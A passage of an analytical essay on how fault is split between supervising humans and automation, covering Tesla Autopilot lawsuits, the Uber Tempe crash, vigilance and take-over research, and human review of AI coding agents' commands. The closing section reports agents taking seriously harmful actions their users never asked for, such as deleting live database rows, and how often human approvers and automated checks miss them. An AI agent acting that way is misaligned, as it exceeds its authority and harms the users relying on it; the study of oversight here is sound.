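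The split may also limit the punitive damages. Florida law generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award. But Tesla (2025) argued in a motion after the trial that the cap applies to the $42.57 million left after subtracting McGee's share, which would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million. It also argued that the US Constitution limits them to $42.57 million, the same amount as Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. On Tesla's reading of the cap, each percentage point of fault moved from the driver to the manufacturer costs the manufacturer $1.29 million in compensation and raises the cap on punitive damages by $3.87 million. The driver's carelessness would therefore reduce both the compensation the manufacturer owes and the cap on its punitive damages, which is odd if punitive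 damages are meant to punish the manufacturer's own conduct.

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle before trial for $60 million, much less than the verdict against it. Tesla's share of the compensation was less than $60 million, so refusing would have been a reasonable bet if only compensation had been at stake.

### Tesla's case against McGee

Tesla's main argument was that McGee alone caused the crash. He drove the road every week and knew about the stop sign. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which prevented the cruise control from braking, and the car had warned him of this. The sensors detected his hands on the wheel for the final 20 seconds. Tesla argued that McGee himself was driving, that he drove badly, and that he might have done the same in any other car. One of the plaintiffs' own experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that McGee might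 have been distracted without Autopilot, and both sides agreed that other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Emergency braking was then designed to keep a car from rear-ending another vehicle in its lane. Making it react to objects beside the road would have caused false alarms and sudden stops, risking rear-end collisions. The car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features but could not operate the brakes. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several other business groups joined, repeats these points on appeal. It adds that manufacturers will leave out safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding more.

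The comparison with other 2019 cars answers the braking claim well, but it is weaker against the claims about geofencing and driver monitoring, which were about whether Autopilot should have been available to McGee at all. Tesla responds that he would have sped and reached for his phone anyway. That may be true, but a driver who restarts Autopilot every time it penalises him for not paying attention is probably relying on it. The jury could reasonably infer that he would have been less likely to take his eyes off the road in a car he had to steer himself.

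McGee's use of the accelerator is harder to deal with. The parties agreed that Autopilot stayed engaged when a driver pressed the pedal up to 20% of the way, and that McGee had pressed it no further. They disagreed about whether pressing it disabled the system's speed control and emergency braking. Either way, the car was steering and McGee was choosing the speed, so he was partly a supervisor and partly an ordinary driver. Pressing the pedal helps Tesla's case, because McGee did more than fail to intervene. But Tesla also chose to let the car keep steering after a driver had overridden the speed limit Tesla had set for that road.

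Tesla argued that if it had to bear some of the fault, McGee's share should have been much closer to 100% than to 67%. In February 2026, Bloom refused to change the verdict. According to Insurance Journal, she said the evidence "more than supports" it and found no new arguments in Tesla's motion. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, responded that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had put it on the road before it was safe. An article on the consumer site CarComplaints, *Benavides v. Tesla*, is openly hostile to the ruling but reports some of the judge's reasoning, including that McGee might not have known he was trusting Autopilot too much and might have had trouble reading the manual's warnings, which she regarded as closer to instructions.

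### The appeal and the failed Florida bill

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla's supporters filed briefs there on 9 July 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, so the 67/33 split could still be overturned. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If it does neither, they want it to remove the punitive damages or at least reduce them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation.

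The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, goes further, arguing that punitive damages should be unavailable when a third party bears primary responsibility for an injury, as the jury found that McGee did. It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, which arose from another fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. A Florida appeals court barred punitive damages in that case because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla likely knew its system would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

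*Banner* could well persuade the Eleventh Circuit, which must apply Florida law. The argument based on McGee's 67% share of the fault is less convincing. If a company sold a system knowing that drivers would misuse it, the driver would often bear most of the fault for the resulting crash, so the driver's share is a poor measure of how badly the company behaved. The jury instructions also allowed punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by Tesla, whatever McGee had done.

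Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit may not help its case. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have certain data from the crash, which an outside researcher later retrieved. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 and called its violations "willful" and "deliberate". A jury needs a car's data to compare what the car detected with what its driver missed, and the manufacturer usually has that data.

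In Florida, Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in the Senate's Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor, Tom Leek, can introduce it again.

### The safety operator in Tempe

Unlike McGee, who supervised his own car for convenience, Rafaela Vasquez was paid to supervise one. On 18 March 2018, she was alone in a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its own self-driving system in Tempe, Arizona. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a dark road away from any pedestrian crossing.

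The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its classification of her switched among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and with each change it discarded its earlier data on her movement. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and it never correctly predicted her path.

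The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the system did nothing until it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

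The alert gave Vasquez only a fifth of a second, which is too little time for anyone to react and stop a car. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and the Board found that she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road and looked up again about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

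The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings as contributing causes: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely when it usually works. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one a few months earlier. Its cameras could have revealed that an operator was using a phone, but it seldom reviewed the recordings. The Board also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

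This resembles an apportionment without the percentages, but no jury could have used it as one because federal law keeps the Board's reports out of civil suits for damages. There was also no civil trial, because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

Only the driver, Vasquez, was criminally charged. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but she did not publish detailed reasons. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

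A civil court would probably have reached a very different result. Uber was both developer and deployer, and as Vasquez's employer it would also have been liable for her carelessness on the job. Together, these roles could have made it responsible for everything except Herzberg's own share of the fault. The criminal process instead convicted Vasquez, who had the least control over the one-second delay, the disabled brakes and the size of the crew. She is an obvious candidate for what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, though not a pure one, because she could have watched the road, and Herzberg might have survived if she had.

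### A conviction and an acquittal of sorts in California

Prosecutors have treated private drivers in much the same way. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. The car ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. According to the Associated Press, a Tesla engineer testified that Riad had a hand on the wheel but that nobody applied the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and in 2023 received two years' probation.

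Riad's case is closer to a pure failure to intervene than McGee's, because there was no report that Riad was pressing the accelerator. But his conviction doesn't imply that Tesla was blameless. A criminal court decides whether the defendant's conduct met the definition of an offence, and a manufacturer can contribute substantially to a crash without giving the driver a defence. Riad and Vasquez both received probation, which might reflect some sympathy for people who had relied on automation, but might equally reflect the terms of a plea or a defendant's record.

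Tesla has also won in front of juries. Micah Lee died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a tree. His estate and two injured passengers claimed that Autopilot had suddenly turned the car. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was not clear Autopilot had been on. In 2023, a jury in Riverside County, California, found no manufacturing defect. Lambert (2026) overlooks this trial in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, writing that Tesla lost badly the one time it did not settle a fatal Autopilot or Full Self-Driving case.

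The jury cleared Tesla without assigning any shares of fault. Once the jurors had found no defect, they had nothing to compare with Lee's conduct. Recording the case as 100% for the driver and 0% for the manufacturer would therefore be a mistake, especially since the main dispute was over what the car had done, not whether Lee should have corrected it. Reuters reported at the time that the jurors reached their verdict on the fourth day of deliberations, by nine votes to three, the narrowest margin California allows in a civil case. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* nevertheless describes the jury as having had "no trouble" in clearing Tesla.

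Another California jury had cleared Tesla earlier in 2023, in a suit by Justine Hsu, whose car hit a kerb while on Autopilot. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had warned drivers clearly enough that the system did not drive itself. The Miami jury heard about similar warnings and still found Tesla partly liable. The verdicts may have differed because of the strikeouts, evidence about earlier crashes, or the fact that the people McGee hit had never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

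### What the settlements hide

Two fatal cases that might have produced more verdicts ended in 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that in one of them, Tesla settled with the daughter of Johna Story, who had sued both the company and the driver. Story, 71, had got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around an earlier accident caused by sun glare. A Tesla hit her at high speed while using Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable system, which a driver must still supervise.

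The other case concerned Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 mph, hit a fire engine parked across the road. His family argued that Tesla's marketing had led him to trust the system too much. Unlike Bloom, Judge Vince Chhabria let claims of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed, and found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". Lambert reports that Tesla settled in September, before a jury could consider whether the name had affected Mendoza's attention.

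Both settlements are confidential, so outsiders don't know what Tesla paid or how the parties assessed the driver's share. In the Story case, they also don't know whether the driver paid anything. Even a published figure would not reveal the driver's percentage of fault, because a settlement also reflects legal costs, publicity and the risk of punitive damages. A manufacturer has good reason to settle the cases it expects to lose and try the ones it expects to win. If Tesla does this, the verdicts will overstate drivers' fault in the typical case, and *Benavides* might be a case that Tesla misjudged.

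The Story case would have been particularly useful because a trial could have tested how much a jury blames a supervisor when the same glare may have impaired both the driver's vision and the car's cameras. In *Benavides*, the driver could have seen the road ahead by looking up. NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which glare, dust or fog impaired the cameras of Tesla's system, and it found that in some of them the system did not alert the driver in time to react.

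The effect of a fault split also depends on who is suing and in which state. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves. Under the Miami jury's split, a driver's family would recover nothing in most states, because the driver's 67% share is above the usual cutoffs. California has no cutoff, so Mendoza's family could have recovered a third of its losses on a defect claim even with the same split.

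There is no standard share of fault for failing to intervene. In the only contested split, the driver's 67% covers speeding, running a stop sign and using a phone as well as not taking over from Autopilot, and the jury did not say how much each contributed. Tesla's 33% can't be attributed to poor driver monitoring alone, because the plaintiffs also alleged other defects and inadequate warnings. Negotiators will probably use these figures anyway, because they have no better ones. The figures would be a poor guide to a case in which the driver was watching the road, kept off the accelerator and had two seconds to react instead of eleven.

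## Can a supervising driver notice a failure and take over in time?

A driver supervising Level 2 automation has to notice a failure, then brake or steer early enough to prevent a crash. A driver can fail at either step. George McGee had plenty of time to stop, but he was looking for his phone. A driver who is watching the road when the car veers towards a barrier may see the danger at once but have too little time to avoid it. At Level 3, drivers are supposed to rely mostly on the car's request to intervene, so the main question is how quickly they respond to it.

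### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that marked German submarines. Although they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his "Clock Test", a pointer moved around a dial in single steps, and participants had to report an occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on monitoring, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

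Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. On especially demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes. A driver's monitoring can therefore get worse during an ordinary commute.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports results from three laboratories. Participants detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at the start, and just over 50% to about 75% after 80 minutes or more. These experiments had about 30 signals an hour. Serious failures of driving automation are much less frequent, and people generally detect a smaller proportion of signals when signals are rarer.

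Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out signals from background noise, offers two explanations. The observer may become less able to tell signals from non-signals, as when a driver doesn't realise that the lorry ahead has stopped. Or the observer may become more reluctant to report a signal, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections. In that case, the driver sees that the lorry has stopped but waits for the car to brake.

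Two experiments published in 1963 supported opposite explanations for why observers detect fewer signals over time. *The vigilance decrement* describes more recent doubts that sensitivity falls, which arose partly because participants in many of the studies raised few false alarms. The observer may also stop paying attention for a while by looking away, nodding off or daydreaming. In all these cases, the car's log might show only that the driver braked late, although a jury would probably judge the cases quite differently.

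### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied the vigilance research to industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave people to do the rest, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and an alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

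Bainbridge also thought that automation makes people worse at taking over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have lost some of that skill. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal. Operators also need time to understand what the system is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

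People in the vigilance studies got worse at monitoring but still detected many of the signals, so Bainbridge's "humanly impossible" is too strong. A driver also has more to look at than a radar observer, and can usually tell whether the car is heading for a lorry without understanding how it makes decisions. Bainbridge's point about taking over applies better to cars and doesn't depend on the half-hour limit. It leads to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. A driver whose car needs help once a year gets almost no practice at taking over, compared with one whose car needs help every day.

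### Trusting a machine that usually works

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested whether steady automation makes people complacent. In a flight simulation, 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

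For half of the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, people with variable automation caught more than 80% of the faults the computer missed. People with constant automation caught far fewer, though both groups had done well when they monitored the gauges by hand.

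The quality of the constant automation made no significant difference. People whose computer missed 7 faults in every 16 were about as complacent as people whose computer missed 2, so constancy seems to have mattered more than quality. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

The instructions may explain some of this. The researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel but also to supervise the computer, so ignoring the gauges was partly a sensible way to divide their attention. A Level 2 driver is not supposed to have other tasks. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports the same pattern in 40 people doing the same tasks, but the set-up is so similar that the 40 may include the original 24.

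A test with only one failure is more relevant to driving than one with 16 in ten minutes, because cars don't fail that often. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) describes such an experiment, with 30-minute sessions. In two of the three task conditions, more participants caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. In the third condition, the timing made no difference. People can therefore become less likely to notice even a single failure as a session goes on, an effect similar to the vigilance decrement, though not on every task.

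### What drivers do on real roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, ran two month-long studies of ordinary driving with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something else with their hands and eyes than when driving unassisted. Some did this more as they got used to the system, and others did it from the start. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), the 29 Volvo drivers were distracted for 30% of the time they used the system.

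The other study gave a 2020 Tesla Model S to 14 people who had never used Autopilot. They drove more than 12,000 miles with it on and received 3,858 warnings about their attention, or about one every three miles. They took about three seconds to respond, usually by nudging the steering wheel. This was usually enough because, as Quartz explains, Autopilot at the time used a sensor that measured force on the wheel to judge attention. Many drivers soon learned how often they had to nudge the wheel, and some carried on with whatever was distracting them between nudges. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said they had learned from the system that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

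These were small samples, and the cars' software has changed since. The 30% figure also doesn't measure how many failures drivers would miss. They may look away mostly on easy stretches of road, where failures are less likely, and a glance at a phone may end before the driver needs to act. Still, many drivers in both studies did other things while using a car that needed their supervision.

*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts for drivers, cites an earlier review which found that people take up other tasks during automated driving in simulators and on real roads, so this behaviour isn't limited to owners of one car model. The review attributed it partly to boredom and the change from driving to passive supervision. Researchers have observed similar behaviour in aviation.

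### When drivers do rescue the car

Drivers also intervene often. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. They selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle, leaving out turns, lane changes and stops at red lights that the system couldn't handle.

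In 65.6% of take-overs that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. The typical gap was only 0.08 seconds. Braking usually switches these systems off, so the figure mainly shows that the driver ended the automation. It doesn't show that drivers spotted trouble long before their cars did.

Another part of the analysis is better evidence of active supervision. Wang and Zhou modelled how drivers brake after taking over, and used the model to estimate what a human would have done in the second before the take-over. They measured "looming", the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the distance between them. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.25 per second. The odds that the driver would take over in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for every 0.01 by which looming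 exceeded the model's prediction for a human driver. Many drivers apparently notice when the car isn't braking as they would, although adding this measure made predictions of take-overs only slightly more accurate.

Some of the interventions look like real rescues. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical clips, and in 43% of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of these approaches, the vehicle ahead was visible on video, but the car's recorded data omitted it, included it late or didn't match the video. In one case, the car barely slowed for much of the approach before the driver braked hard.

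But the dataset can't show how often supervision works, because it contains only take-overs and so leaves out any driver who never looked up. The recordings also came from cars running openpilot-based driving or logging software, and some were contributed by users of that software, who may be more interested in driving automation than most motorists. The result is compatible with the IIHS findings, because a driver who brakes for a car that cuts in one day may be reading a message when it happens another day.

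The risk of a crash often rises in the seconds after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 take-overs in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower point in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

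### How long it takes to respond

Take-over time is the time between a warning or critical event and the driver's first intervention. It includes perceiving the warning, working out what to do, getting hands and feet back to the controls, and beginning to steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

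Zhang and colleagues also looked at experiments that directly compared two conditions. This is a better way to find out what slows people down, because most other features of the experiment stay the same.

| What the experiments compared | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---:|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| A long time budget, compared with a short one | +1.35 seconds |
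| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert (few studies) | +1.19 seconds |
| Surrounding traffic, compared with none (few studies) | +0.49 seconds |
| A hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds |
| A take-over request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| A second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone (few studies) | −1.41 seconds |

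Having to put down a handheld device delays a driver's takeover more than a hands-free visual task does. Across all the studies, drivers took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over when they were holding a device and 2.54 seconds when they weren't. This 1.07-second gap is smaller than the 1.33 seconds in the table because the studies also differed in other ways, such as how urgent the situation was.

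Drivers also take much longer to respond when they have a larger time budget, which is the time between the warning or event and the harm. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average take-over times of 1.14 seconds with a three-second budget, 2.05 with four seconds, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first. The highest average, 19.79 seconds, seems to come from an experiment that gave participants a 60-second countdown, so it reflects an unhurried handover.

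### Why the average is a poor guide

The 2.72-second figure therefore depends on both how fast people can respond and how fast they thought they needed to, so it does not measure a reasonable driver's reaction time.

Crashes also depend on the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues stress that collision risk comes from outliers, and that their data can't be used to set a safe time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that take-over times are typically right-skewed, meaning that a minority of drivers take much longer than average. Some drivers in the experiments never responded. They have no take-over time, so researchers leave them out of the average, which therefore excludes the people who would be most likely to crash.

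Participants in experiments also have advantages that ordinary drivers lack. In 486 of the 520 averages, a take-over request told them when to act, whereas a Level 2 system may fail without warning. Most studies also tested the same people more than once, and first attempts were a second slower. A driver in a real crash will often face that kind of failure for the first time.

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, which is another source of doubt, though it isn't obvious whether simulator times are too long or too short. People may respond less urgently when they know they can't be hurt, which would make simulator times too long. Liang and colleagues discuss 1,143 take-overs reported by four car manufacturers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. This is less than half the simulator-based average, but it may be a poor guide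 to ordinary motorists if the manufacturers used practised test drivers.

Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, found signs that simple experiments can overestimate how well drivers take over. They grouped 36 simulator studies by their methods. Drivers took over faster and crashed less often in the simpler set-ups, which had no secondary task and less realistic simulators. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator realism after controlling for other factors, so the lack of a secondary task may explain more of the difference than the simulator does. Only eight of the 36 studies reported crash rates, which is a serious gap if the aim is to find out how well supervision prevents crashes.

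A fast response may also be a bad one, because drivers with very little time sometimes brake or steer too violently. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short take-over time can be a sign of danger, since people respond fastest when they are about to hit something. A court that compared a driver's take-over time with the average would not learn whether the driver did the right thing.

### An example at 100 km/h

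Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) towards a stationary lorry when it issues a take-over request. If the driver takes over in 2.72 seconds, the car travels about 76 metres before the driver touches the controls. If the driver takes 3.61 seconds, the average for people holding a device, it travels about 100 metres.

The car then has to stop. If the driver immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, stopping takes another 55 metres. The time budget needed to stop before reaching the lorry is

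required time budget = take-over time + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate).

The last term is 27.8 ÷ 14, or about 2.0 seconds. The average driver therefore needs a budget of 4.7 seconds, and one who takes 3.61 seconds to respond needs 5.6.

To estimate how many drivers would miss a given time budget, it is necessary to know how much individuals vary. A 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, reported this for young drivers who were reading when they received a request with both sound and a visual alert. Their average was also 3.61 seconds, by coincidence, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. The estimate below assumes that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for right-skewed data. If *m* is the average and *s* the standard deviation, the logarithm of the take-over time then has

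variance σ² = ln(1 + *s*² ÷ *m*²) and mean μ = ln(*m*) − σ² ÷ 2.

For these drivers, σ is about 0.47 and μ about 1.17. The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is the share of a standard normal distribution above (ln *t* − μ) ÷ σ. The last column gives a comparison with young drivers in a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, who had no other task and little traffic around them. They averaged 2.58 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.97.

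| Time budget | Readers who have not yet acted | Readers who act too late to stop | Drivers with no other task who act too late to stop |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 seconds | 18% | 56% | 27% |
| 7 seconds | 5% | 17% | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 1% | 3% | under 0.1% |

With seven seconds available, the average driver who is reading has more than a second to spare, but about one in six still can't stop in time. This fits two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe. One concluded that less than seven seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver, and the other that ten seconds seemed adequate.

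The percentages are rough. The readers in Li's experiment were not in an urgent situation and would probably have reacted faster if they had seen a lorry ahead, so some of the difference between the two groups is due to urgency rather than reading. A driver may also be able to steer around the lorry. On the other hand, all of these people received a warning and knew they were in an experiment, and the tail of the lognormal curve doesn't include anyone who has fallen asleep.

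Even a good supervisor can do little when the time budget is very short. At two seconds, nobody could stop the car, because braking alone uses up the whole budget. At three seconds, a driver who responded in 1.14 seconds, the average for budgets of that length, would still hit the lorry, but at about 25 km/h instead of 100. In such a case, a distracted driver could not have prevented the collision by paying attention, but might have prevented a death. Causation may therefore depend on which injury the court is considering.

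### What helps, and by how much

Mackworth found that urging his participants to be especially attentive had no effect on the vigilance decrement, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate it. *The vigilance decrement* also describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement. An owner's manual that tells drivers to stay alert is more like the urging than the feedback, so it seems unlikely to help. An attention reminder might work as an interruption, but the Autopilot drivers in the IIHS study learned to respond to theirs almost automatically.

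Giving people some of the work back is more promising. Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) found that participants were poor at detecting automation failures during their first 40 minutes with an automated system. Some of them then did the task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures when the automation returned. A car could similarly prompt its driver to take over for a while on an easy road, although each transfer would carry a small risk.

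Practice also makes people faster at taking over. They improve by one second between the first and second attempts, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. Zhang and colleagues recommend focusing more on preparing and training drivers and less on inventing new kinds of alert. They also suggest that drivers should not use handheld devices if urgent take-overs are possible, and that a mounted display would be safer. The experiments they reviewed lasted only a session or two, so it isn't clear how long the benefit of practice lasts. Bainbridge argued that unused skills deteriorate, so drivers would probably need to repeat the practice.

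Alerts can help a good deal, but not when the system has failed to detect the hazard. Replacing a visual alert with a sound or vibration cut response time by 1.41 seconds on average, or about 39 metres of travel at 100 km/h, though few studies tested this. Alerts that also indicated the direction of the hazard did not make people respond faster, but they might help them choose the right response.

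The most direct remedy is to give drivers more time to take over, which better sensors could do by detecting hazards further away. Liang and colleagues advise against making every warning as early as possible, because drivers may mistake a very early one for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, so that a driver who is reading would get more warning than one who is watching the road. They consider this approach promising but say it needs further research.

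To make such a prediction, the car has to detect what the driver is doing. A steering-wheel sensor is bad at this, since a person can nudge the wheel without looking up from a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze would be harder to fool. The IIHS studies support stronger monitoring, but they measured how drivers adapted to the systems they had and didn't estimate how many failures a camera would help drivers catch. A gaze camera would also have trouble detecting that a driver is daydreaming while facing the road, or sees the lorry but assumes the car will brake.

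## How often do people catch dangerous actions by software agents?

Experiments suggest that people miss most dangerous commands when these are rare and technical, even though a supervisor answering approval prompts has more time to react than a driver and could in principle stop every bad command by reading it. People do better when a request describes its consequences in plain language, or when something has visibly gone wrong.

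### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the other 910 approved it, as the engineer in the invented case did.

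Refusals also became rarer as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, although differences between testers may contribute, because those who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50.

Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, the AI reviewer that can stand in for the user. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well early and late in a session. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the check stopped and how many only the tester stopped, and the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

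| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have stopped about 16, so the commands the check missed were probably harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of all the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

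### Would people do better at their own work?

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. An engineer looking at a client's live records has more reason to read carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result measures the proportion of people who refused one but not how much individuals differ. Everyone may have roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or a careful minority may notice nearly everything and the rest almost nothing. A court judging one engineer would want to know which is true, as would anyone considering using 13.6% in a formula for fault.

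Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated check the default, so it was also arguing for a product change. The company chose the comparison, though that is no reason to doubt the counts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less favorable result for the check, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The article says that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Some of the 52 were included because an Anthropic employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch an agent's mistakes in their own work.

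Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was 2.4% in sessions that used the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

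### Commands and plans

Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also accept nearly all of them, and the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. It is more concerning given the experiment and the same company's report that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The difference probably has a lot to do with what the supervisor is looking at. A plan describes what the agent means to do before it starts, and the user usually has an opinion about that, whereas a command appears partway through the work as a line of code whose effect the user has to figure out. People evidently read plans, but their rejections don't necessarily show that they would notice a dangerous step, since many may only mean that the user preferred a different design.

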